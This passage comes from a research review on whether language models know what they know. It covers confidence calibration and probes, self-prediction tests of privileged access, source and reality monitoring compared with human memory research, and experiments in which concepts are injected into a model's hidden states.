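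Other comparisons found smaller differences in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studies a model that forecasts world events, and reports a calibration error of 0.044 for a probe of the model's internal activity and 0.093 for its stated confidence. Forecasts that the model gave a 93% chance proved right 70% of the time. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports errors of 0.125 and 0.141 for two probes, and 0.130 for a frequency score based on the model's outputs. A model's internal activity is therefore not always a better source of confidence estimates than its outputs.

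Small models are especially bad at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with three to nine billion parameters give a rating near the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The spread of their token probabilities is a much better guide to whether they are right. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that stated confidence worked like a yes-or-no check of whether an output looked plausible, even when a probe could detect that the model was working from corrupted input. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), ratings also varied with how the same request was phrased, though less in larger models.

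### Why the rating and the internal signal differ

A model may represent its likely accuracy separately from the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked, but the directions they found were almost at right angles. Miao and Ungar infer that the model contains good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

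The angle alone is weak evidence for this. If *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the two probe directions and Σ records how the entries of the hidden state vary together, the correlation between the probes' scores is

$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

Because of Σ, two directions at right angles can still give strongly correlated scores. The same objection applies to the claim in Kumaran and colleagues' follow-up that error detection is independent of P(IK) because the two probes are nearly at right angles. Their stronger evidence is that, after they controlled for P(IK), the hidden state at the line break still helped predict which answers Gemma would change.

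Miao and Ungar also compared directions between group averages and got a different result. When a model only rated its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were somewhat aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the two directions were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. The relation between a model's accuracy and its stated confidence may therefore depend on whether it also solves the problem in that reply.

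Another explanation is that part of the model raises confidence ratings whatever the answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for components that raised confidence in wrong answers in two models with three billion parameters. The most important components were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across three sets of questions. Further tests suggested that they responded much more to the presence of an answer than to whether it was right.

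Moderately weakening ten of these components cut the calibration error of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.570 to 0.063 on one question set. Replacing their activity with an average cut the error further, to 0.018, but gave a worse Brier score (0.161 instead of 0.146). Since the questions and answers were the same, the replacement probably also removed some information about which answers were right, so the components are unlikely to be purely a source of bias.

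This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' account, because a model might store an informative evaluation after its answer and then inflate it when producing the rating. Both groups ran experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, but neither tested the two mechanisms together.

The gap also depends on what the probe detects. Xi and colleagues tested how well their probe could tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Its ROC area fell to 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for the other model, no better than counting how often each answer occurred. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as choosing the most common one. The probe read the hidden state after the model had finished reasoning, but most of its success came from identifying questions the model could answer, and in that respect it was closer to P(IK) than to P(True).

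## Whether a model consults its own state or judges by the question

A model that declines to give the birthday of a minor medieval bishop may have detected that it doesn't have the date, or it may only have learned from human writing that hardly anyone knows such birthdays. In both cases its confidence will tend to match its accuracy, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too.

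The case for genuine self-monitoring has three premises:

1. A model's judgments about whether it knows something track whether it is right.
2. They track this better than an outsider could by reading the question.
3. A signal inside the model about its own knowledge causes the judgments.

P(IK) and Gemma 3's stated ratings are already good evidence that models track their own accuracy. But a record of how often *other* models answer each question correctly would also track a model's accuracy. To show that a model consults its own state, we therefore need evidence of *privileged access*, which is information about a system that the system can use and an outsider can't obtain. We also need evidence that this information causes the model's judgments, because a model might hold private information that only a researcher's probe uses.

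### Two games without self-report

Models learn from so much human writing that they can produce a convincing account of themselves without any self-knowledge. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore disregards models' statements about themselves and tests whether they can use self-knowledge to win a game. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure.

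Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 3. Each model first took a baseline test of 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

In the Delegate Game, the model and an imaginary teammate try to get as many right answers as possible between them. The model first sees a record of 50 questions that shows its own answers, ungraded, and whether the teammate was right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate. A good player keeps the questions it is likely to get right.

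A model could do this fairly well just by passing on questions that look hard. To allow for that, Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which measure how far two things go together once the influence of others is removed. With a single cue *z*, the formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Here *x* is whether the model kept the question, and *y* is whether it had answered correctly in the baseline test. The cues included the question's topic, length and answer type and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

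Many models still kept the questions they could answer, instead of delegating them, more often than chance would explain. But the highest partial correlation was only 0.3, and few models showed the effect on all four question sets. A correct answer in the baseline test is a crude measure of confidence, since it could be a lucky guess. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also measured how widely the model spread probability over the answer options in that test. This predicted delegation better, with a partial correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better on both measures.

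Visible signs of a question's difficulty often predicted the models' choices at least as well as their own past performance did, but some of these signs misled them. Several models delegated questions that called for a number more often, although they were better than average at those. Of the question features that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% did so in the wrong direction. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

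Poor control may explain part of this. OpenAI's models nearly always kept too many questions, and some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Models also changed their baseline answer on almost 30% of the questions they kept, so their confidence during the game may have differed from what Ackerman measured beforehand.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test with its earlier answer blanked out, along with a message, not always true, that the answer was wrong. It must now give a different one. To do this reliably, it has to work out what it would have said. Because any change of wording alters some answers, Ackerman compared the result with a neutral version in which the message is that the response was lost:

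$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{changes when told "wrong"} - \text{changes when told "lost"}}{1 - \text{changes when told "lost"}}$$

The two rates are shares of all answers, so a lift of 1 means the model never repeats itself. The best models reached a lift of about 0.5.

A model might also change its answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic, so Ackerman checked for each of these. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, passed every check on both multiple-choice sets. For example, when they changed an answer, they tended to pick the option that had been their second choice in the baseline test.

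Models changed their answers more often when they had originally been uncertain. This is odd because a person who could foresee their own answer should fail to avoid it mainly when unsure what it would be. The message may only weaken whichever answer is forming, which would be enough to change a close decision but not a clear one. That would still depend on the model's own state, but it would require less than predicting an answer and then avoiding it.

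In a poster on the same work, Ackerman (2026) calls the models' metacognition "limited but real". He also concedes that the games can't remove every surface cue. Even a long list of question features may omit something a model can pick up from the text.

### Asking a second model

Another way to test what the question reveals is to have a second model make the predictions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own replies to a prompt without first writing the reply, such as whether the next number in a sequence would be even or what the second letter of the answer would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one. If the first model's self-knowledge came only from those training examples, the second model should predict the first model's replies equally well.

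After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama predicted it (49.4% to 36.6%), so the advantage wasn't simply due to one model being a better predictor. Giving GPT-4o more examples didn't close the gap, as its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

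Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

They suggest that the model runs a small simulation of itself. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally compute "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why models failed to predict the length of their replies or the sentiment of a film review they would write, since these depend on more text than a model can work out before its first word. Llama's advantage in predicting itself also disappeared when the task was to predict whether it would give in to a user's hints or doubts. Llama's predictions were right 74.5% of the time and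 GPT-4o's 76.5%.

Self-simulation is a kind of privileged access, but it isn't the same as a sense of knowing. A model can predict that it would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia without detecting that the answer is wrong. Binder and colleagues also make this distinction.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) argues that the second model in such tests may do worse simply because it is very different from the first. A more similar model might have predicted the first model as well as the first predicted itself. The study compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and did not train them to predict themselves.

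Grammar suits this test because researchers can measure a model's knowledge of it directly, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, or indirectly, by asking the model which sentence is better. Song and colleagues checked whether a model's replies matched its own probabilities more closely than other models' probabilities, after allowing for how similar the models were.

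The replies were usually correct, but their correlation with the model's own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and the probabilities of closely related models matched the replies about as well. A second experiment, on predicting words, gave the same result.

The allowance for similarity needs some care, because it could hide real introspection. Let *M<sub>A</sub>* be model A's preferences when asked, and *D<sub>A</sub>* and *D<sub>B</sub>* the preferences implied by the probabilities of models A and B. If A's replies were noisy readings of its own probabilities, then

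$$\rho(M_A, D_B) = \rho(M_A, D_A)\times\rho(D_A, D_B)$$

In that case similarity alone would explain how well A's replies matched any other model, and A would have no further advantage in matching itself. So the lack of that advantage doesn't settle the matter. But Song and colleagues found that, for a given level of similarity, the replies matched unrelated models slightly better than they matched the model itself. This suggests that the replies depend more on something models have in common than on each model's own probabilities.

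Later studies have found mixed evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models do, even stronger ones. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in leading models. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the second-model test on two models with eight billion parameters, training them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

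In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from records of their past behaviour, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they then did. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. A model may therefore be able to predict its next word but still predict its general behaviour less accurately than an outside observer with the same records.

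### Private information about facts

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) applied the same logic to whether a model knows the answer to a question, which none of these experiments tested. The researchers trained probes on hidden states at the end of the question to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes used the model's own hidden states, while others used those of a different model given the same question.

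Across all questions, the other model's activity usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as the model's own activity did. But the models were right and wrong on the same questions about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so a probe that detected whether Llama knew an answer would often be right about Qwen too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activity was the better predictor for facts, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of model and question set, but it had no advantage for mathematics.

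The choice of questions favours the model's own probe, because on these questions any sign that the other model will succeed predicts the wrong result for this one. The advantage would be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions. It is still evidence that hidden states contain information about a particular model's knowledge, and it agrees with the small differences Kadavath and colleagues found when they compared P(IK) in two models trained on different text. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports no consistent advantage for self-prediction among five models, but agreement between models could have hidden a small one there too.

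The contrast between facts and mathematics makes sense because an equation's difficulty is largely visible in the equation, while a model's knowledge of a bishop's birthday depends on what was in its training text. Yet in Ackerman's Delegate Game, models were no better at judging factual questions than scientific reasoning questions. They may therefore have private information about their factual knowledge but barely use it when deciding whether to answer.

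### What the internal signal is about

Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma 3's confidence ratings by altering its hidden state just after it answered, which is direct evidence that the hidden state affects confidence in an answer already given. But every judgment a model makes has some internal cause, even one based entirely on how hard the question looks. The difficult part of the third premise is showing that the signal is about the model's *own knowledge*.

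*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily researchers can mistake a model's judgments about its input for introspection. Ji-An and colleagues had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states. The model then learned from examples to predict a new sentence's group, apparently by reading its own activity. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did as well as the model using only the word representations that enter the first layer. When they based the groups on an arbitrary direction in the hidden states, unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

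They found the same problem in a study of conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and a false statement in the prompt. The task was to predict the strength of the model's own belief on a three-level scale. The original study reported 48% accuracy for Gemma 3 27B, but a classifier that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%.

Besides privileged access, Singh and colleagues require *second-order computation*, meaning that the model represents something about its own representations and doesn't merely use them. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeded some threshold might be very accurate without representing what had been altered. By this standard, accurate reports alone cannot establish introspection, and the researchers conclude that nobody has yet shown metacognitive monitoring in language models.

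This standard is demanding, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some other accounts of self-knowledge are easier to satisfy. A model that abstained because it had no birthday stored would be useful even if a simple alarm produced the abstention. For preventing fabrication, whether the alarm responds to the missing fact or to the question's surface features matters more than whether the model meets this standard.

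### Cues, and whose memory they concern

People also use cues to judge what they know. Reder's subjects relied on the familiarity of an arithmetic problem, and Koriat's on how many letters came to mind. According to *The Self-Reference Effect in Metamemory and the Role of Beliefs*, even type size affects people's predictions of what they will remember. This is the usual reply to the objection that a model judging by cues has no self-knowledge, only a sense of which questions tend to be hard.

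The reply is only partly right, because some of the cues people use to judge themselves are private. Anyone can see how long a question is, but only the student in Koriat's study knew which letters had come to mind. *Predicting others' memory performance* (2017) found that people judge other people's memories less accurately than their own because they can't tell how each person processed the material.

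A model that judges by whether it recognises a name is both using a cue and consulting its own state, because recognition depends on the text the model was trained on. The cue can still mislead. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, named one he did not write. Declining a question because its answer is a number is different, since that judgement depends only on the question.

Whether the rater has private cues also matters in the best-known comparison of people's and models' predictions about memory. *Judgments of learning distinguish humans from large language models in predicting memory* (Huff and Ulakci, 2025) used sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house." Each followed a sentence on the same topic or a different one. Seventy-eight people rated how memorable the misleading sentences were and later took a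 test on which ones they had seen. Three OpenAI models rated the same sentences.

The table shows how strongly higher ratings went with better recognition *by the people*.

| Who gave the ratings | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.013 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.027 |

Only the people's ratings predicted recognition reliably, and Huff and Ulakci conclude that models need better self-monitoring. But nobody tested the models' memory. The people predicted their own performance, while the models predicted strangers' performance from a prompt that didn't mention whose memory was at issue. Navarro Baez et al. (2024), in *Predicting the memorability of scene pictures*, distinguish judging how memorable something is in general from predicting one's own later memory.

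Huff and Ulakci list this asymmetry as a limitation. A fairer comparison would have had people predict other people's memory. The 95% intervals for sentences on the same topic are also wide, at 0.018 to 0.316 for people and −0.159 to 0.248 for GPT-4o, so the difference between people and GPT-4o might be due to chance. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models can judge their own knowledge.

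### Self-knowledge or imitation

Steyvers and Peters take a middle position. They cite Binder and colleagues' results as a possible parallel to human introspection, along with experiments in which models trained to prefer risky choices could describe that preference. But they warn that models may only appear to engage in metacognition as people do. For example, when interpreting an uncertain statement, models are more likely than people to confuse the speaker's belief with their own. Steyvers and Peters take this as a sign that models are worse at separating knowledge of themselves from knowledge of other minds.

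They also treat a model's explicit statement of its confidence as the true test of metacognition, whereas Ackerman considers such statements untrustworthy and avoids them. The two approaches test different abilities, since a model could act on a confidence signal without being able to describe it, or describe its confidence fluently by copying how people talk.

Binder and colleagues present their work as a challenge to the view, which they associate with Emily Bender and her co-authors, that language models merely imitate their training text. On that view, a model expresses doubt where a human writer would. This fits much of the evidence, including the finding that some models declined questions based on how hard the questions looked. When Ackerman's prompt left room for explanation, Claude Opus 4.1 gave reasons for delegating that were often inconsistent with one another.

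Imitation of human doubt doesn't easily explain the other findings. GPT-4o could partly avoid repeating an answer it couldn't see, although no human author has written down which answer it would give to an obscure multiple-choice question. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed accordingly, which human writing wouldn't explain either. Both findings concern a model's ability to predict its own answers. The evidence that models draw on private information about what they know is weaker. It rests mainly on the modest correlations in the Delegate Game and on probes that read information the models may not use.

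## Telling where information came from, in people and in models

A person can be sure of a fact without remembering where they learned it. *Source monitoring* is working out where a piece of information came from, and *reality monitoring* is the specific case of distinguishing what one perceived from what one produced oneself. Both are relevant to fabrication because a remembered birthday and an invented one can differ only in their origin.

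### How people infer the source of a memory

Early in her career, the psychologist Marcia Johnson had people listen to short stories. In one, a spy throws a secret document into a fireplace. Listeners often claimed later to have heard that the spy burned the document, although the story never mentioned a fire. Johnson recalls in the column *Reality Monitoring* that such results raised the question of what keeps people from losing track of reality altogether, if understanding a story adds so much to it.

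Johnson and Carol Raye proposed an answer in 1981 and called the process reality monitoring. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) made it part of a framework that covers all kinds of sources.

The framework starts from the idea that memories carry no label of their source. People instead infer the source from the memory's content, which may include sights and sounds, a time and place, emotions, and traces of mental effort such as deliberately forming an image. Memories of real events usually contain more perceptual detail and context, and fewer traces of mental effort, than memories of imagined events. People similarly infer that they know an answer from how familiar the question seems.

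In the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell explain that most judgments about where a memory came from are quick, but people can also reason more slowly. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may then recall that Frank was out of town that week. Mistakes are unavoidable because memories from different sources have overlapping features, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. An everyday mistake is telling a joke to the person who told it to you, because you remember the joke well but not who told it. More serious failures, including confabulation, can follow damage to the frontal regions of the brain.

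If people rely on perceptual detail to tell real events from imagined ones, they should confuse the two more often when the imagined events are more like real ones. *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice* (Johnson, Foley and Leach, 1988) tested this with 24 students. Each student heard an assistant say 15 words and imagined hearing 15 others in their own voice, the assistant's or another person's. A few minutes later, the students took a surprise test on these 30 words and 30 new ones.

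| Voice the students imagined | Old and new words told apart | Source correct, for words recognised as old | Imagined words judged "heard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 84% | 89% | 12% |
| Another person's | 77% | 78% | 17% |
| The assistant's | 80% | 62% | 44% |

Students who had imagined the assistant's voice judged more of their imagined words "heard" (44%) than "imagined" (34%). Yet they recognised which words were old about as well as the other groups did, so their difficulty was in identifying the source. The groups had only seven to nine students each, but a second experiment gave a similar result. In it, 15 women imagined words in their own voice and in the speaker's, and they correctly identified the source 75% of the time for their own voice and 64% for the speaker's.

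People also tend to mistake words they supplied for words they were given more often than the reverse. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) found this in *Monitoring what is real*, where they gave 45 people familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", some complete and some with the second word missing for them to fill in. One explanation is that people expect to remember thinking of a word, so when they don't remember doing so, they conclude that it came from outside.

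### Three source questions for a model

For a language model, "Where did this come from?" can mean three different things.

| Question | Example | What could help the model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did it learn this in training, or is it in the conversation? | A birthday it gives after reading an article the user pasted | The article, which is still in the text the model receives |
| Did the user say this, or did the model? | Who proposed meeting on Tuesday | The markers that open each speaker's turn |
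| Is it recalling this or making it up? | The birthday of a little-known person | Differences in its hidden states |

Within a conversation, the markers on each turn give a model real source labels, which people lack. These labels remain available as long as the relevant turns are still in the text the model receives, but the model may not use them. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) point out in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that even when a document is in the prompt, the model's answer is not guaranteed to come from it. The model may be answering from what it learned in training.

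No marker separates recalled facts from invented ones. To tell them apart, a model has only internal signals, such as name recognition or Gemma 3's evaluation of its own answer. These signals are closer to the cues people use than to a label.

### Why training keeps little record of sources

Knowing which document a sentence came from rarely helps a model predict the next token, and every document adjusts the same parameters, so the model does not store documents separately. Khalifa and colleagues attribute models' unreliable citations to this failure to track sources. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies from 2023 and 2024 which found that models without a search tool invented as many as 86% or 91% of their references. Even the real references were often the wrong ones for the claim.

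Khalifa and colleagues tried to add the missing record through *source-aware training*. They gave every training document an identifier and then taught the model to give an identifier along with each answer. If *z* is the question, *r* the answer and *c* the identifier, the model learns

$$P(r, c \mid z) = P(r \mid z) \times P(c \mid r, z)$$

Ordinary training on questions and answers covers only the probability of the answer, not the probability of the source once the model has given that answer.

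The researchers used 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people, with each fact in only one document. Each document had an identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the first letters of the surnames in it. They trained a small model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the documents, then used questions about half of them to teach it to cite its sources. Finally, they tested whether it could cite the other half.

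When the identifier appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model answered questions but could rarely cite the source. The researchers suggest that the model associates an identifier at the end with the whole document, whereas a question concerns a single fact. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first choice of source was right for 47.3% of those answers.

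Repeating the identifier increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Placing the identifier once at the end and teaching the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it added less text and also worked reasonably well. With either method, the model needed to see each document several times with its sentences in a different order.

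The model seems to have done more than match surnames in the questions to surnames in the identifiers. For pairs of questions about people with the same surname, the ten most likely identifiers hardly overlapped, and 39.8% of citations were still correct when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers. But the researchers allowed the model to produce only identifiers that existed, so it could not invent a source.

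Huang and colleagues moved to real documents, including Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, and used titles as identifiers. Adding the title to each document helped the model cite passages it had memorised word for word, but not facts that were paraphrased or combined in a question. Repeating the title near each fact helped only slightly. The researchers therefore generated extra training questions, some about the contents of a named document and others that required the model to name the documents behind an answer.

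This raised the share of correct citations on every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points, in two Qwen 2.5 models with three and seven billion parameters. Performance was still improving when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original collection. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered more questions correctly than these small models but cited sources less reliably.

A correct citation doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that source. Qwen had probably seen many of the Wikipedia facts in other documents, so it may have learned to name a title that supports an answer rather than the source it learned the answer from. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this problem by using invented people, and Huang and colleagues avoid it by using newly written fictional documents in their test.

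Another approach searches the model's training data and leaves the model unchanged. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) treats a question as unanswerable until a search finds a training document that contains the answer. The search finds documents that share words with the question and the correct answer, and a language model judges the relevance of up to 100 of them. If none of the 100 is relevant but more remain, the researchers discard the question. This method can show whether a model had the chance to learn a fact, but it requires access to the training data and doesn't help the model identify its sources.

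### Whose word was it?

It should be easier to tell whether the user or the model said something, since the conversation records who said what. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested this by adapting the word-pair task from research on people. They used six open models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, a variant of each designed to run at lower numerical precision, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

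On half the trials, the model received two words and had to repeat the second. On the other half, it received one word and had to supply a second to go with it. It then judged whether the second word was "external" or "internal" and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. Because the model wrote the second word in both cases, it had to determine whether the word had also appeared in the user's message.

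In the first experiment, the model judged each pair either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six models identified their own words correctly 100% of the time, but this was made easier because the word was still in view and most models tended to answer "internal". Gemma 3 12B correctly identified only 47.9% of the supplied words when the task was spread over several turns.

Some errors began before the source judgment, when a model failed to copy the supplied word. If it wrote a different word, the right source is unclear. When Gemma 3 12B did the whole task in one reply, it miscopied 63.2% of supplied words but judged the source correctly for every word it copied correctly. Spreading the task over several turns cut copying errors to 10.4%, but its accuracy in judging the source of correctly copied words fell to 53.5%, barely better than chance.

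The second experiment added a delay. Models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before judging the sources of all of them. In half of the runs, they received feedback after each response. The table shows the average results for the six models. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Own words correct | Supplied words correct | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.46% | 76.34% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.68% | 56.50% | 56.6% |
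| All runs | 47.57% | 66.42% | 57.0% |

After the delay, models did better on supplied words than on their own. Ranjan and colleagues connect this with Johnson's framework, in which perceived events leave more detailed memories. A bias towards answering "external" is a simpler explanation for most of the difference. Without feedback, most models could hardly distinguish the two kinds of word, with a *d′* near zero. In 376 of 400 runs, the lower-precision Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong. People are biased in the same direction, but they also distinguish the two sources well above chance.

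Feedback removed the difference between own and supplied words without raising average accuracy, but individual models changed in opposite directions. Llama 3.3 70B already distinguished the sources well without feedback, and feedback raised its *d′* on the shorter lists from 2.01 to 2.28. Gemma 3 12B's *d′* fell to −0.95, meaning it called supplied words its own more often than it did the words it had produced. It had some information about the source but reversed the labels. Feedback also more than tripled the odds of a copying error.

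The models were about as confident in their wrong judgments as in their right ones. Across all runs that included both, average confidence differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Without feedback, it was 0.06 points higher for right judgments; with feedback, it was 0.06 points lower. Confidence varied far more between models than between right and wrong judgments.

With feedback on the shorter lists, Llama 3.3 tended to be more confident in its wrong judgments than in its right ones, with an area under the type 2 ROC curve of 0.34. But the researchers attribute this to a difference between its confidence about its own words and its confidence about supplied words. Among supplied words alone, feedback made Llama's confidence a better guide to its accuracy. The researchers also suggest a link to *ownership bias*, a model's higher confidence in an answer presented as its own.

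One weakness of the comparison with human memory is that a person tested after a delay has to remember the words, while a model usually has the whole conversation available. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum length of the available text at the software's default. If a conversation exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have dropped out and the model could only have guessed their source. Llama 3.3's good results make this unlikely for that model, but some of the other models' failures may reflect missing text instead of poor source monitoring.

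### Noticing an injected concept

A model's account of its internal state is hard to check when nobody knows what that state is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) addresses this problem by creating a known state. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a Claude model's hidden state after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction for the concept of bread. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the direction to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

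A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. A model that mentioned the concept first might have worked out the answer by reading its own reply. Claude Opus 4.1, the newest of the nine models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and injection strength. None of the nine reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection.

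Most attempts failed. Injecting "ocean" once led the model to deny detecting anything and then add, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it seemed to notice the injection in 2 of 50 replies. Lindsey warns that the models' more colourful descriptions of what they noticed may be invented.

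*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies how this detection works, mainly in Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. In one setting, the model detected about 39% of injected concepts. By default, "gate" features in its later layers promote the answer "No". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, each responding to particular kinds of change, and together they suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gate features to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

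The arrangement resembles the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer questions about people unless it recognises the name. Models use largely different features to name the injected concept than to detect the injection, so a model can notice that something has changed without identifying it.

Training a model as an assistant seems to create this ability. Gemma's base model reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released versions from each stage of its training. In those versions, false alarms persisted after training on good replies alone and disappeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

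Other parts of post-training may hide the ability. The researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, on the theory that it also makes the model deny having thoughts. At a weaker injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single set of numbers to add to the model's activity, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, with no false alarms. This training taught the model to report injections, so the gain doesn't show how much the model would notice without it in ordinary use.

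Several researchers have questioned whether these results show introspection:

- **A push towards "Yes".** Godet found that steering made Mistral-22B more inclined to answer "Yes" even to questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Lindsey saw no such increase in Opus 4.1 on unrelated questions, and Godet later found above-chance detection in a task without yes-or-no answers. In Gemma, opposite directions sometimes both triggered detection, which a single "Yes" direction can't explain.
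- **A route around the internal state.** Morris and Plunkett point out that an intervention might produce an accurate report without the model consulting the state it reports. They consider detection the best available test against this, because the concept of bread has no obvious connection with the idea of an injection.
- **Text that looks out of place.** Lederman and Mahowald suggest that steering changes what the model expects to read, so the prompt itself begins to look unusual. They find that this explains some of the detection but not all of it.

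The gate circuit makes it unlikely that a general bias towards "Yes" explains Gemma's results. But the circuit also looks much like the simple alarm that Singh and colleagues imagined. Such an alarm may not respond to fabrication, because an injection is an artificial disturbance, while a model that invents a birthday is working normally.

### Disowning words it did not choose

Two of Lindsey's other experiments are closer to reality monitoring. In one, the model read a sentence while Lindsey injected an unrelated concept into its hidden states at those words. All nine models did well above chance both at repeating the sentence exactly and at naming a word related to the injected concept when asked what they were thinking about, so they did not simply mistake the injection for text. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, because the exact words and more abstract content may occupy different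 layers, and the model would only need to use the right one.

The other experiment used a feature of chat software that lets a user write part of the Assistant's reply. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the answer was an accident.

Opus 4.1 could have reached this conclusion by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. To test this, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the hidden states for the original sentence, before the planted word. The model then apologised for the word much less often and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the planted word, did not have the same effect. The model's judgment therefore depends partly on its internal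 activity before the word appeared, not just on the visible text.

In Johnson's framework, traces of mental effort similarly help people recognise a thought as their own. The result also resembles a theory of movement that Garrison and colleagues discuss, in which the brain keeps a copy of each command and compares it with what the body then does. If the two match, the action feels like one's own. Lindsey suggests the model similarly compares a word with its earlier prediction, perhaps because this helps it detect when users insert words into its responses. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in the other models. It also peaked at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

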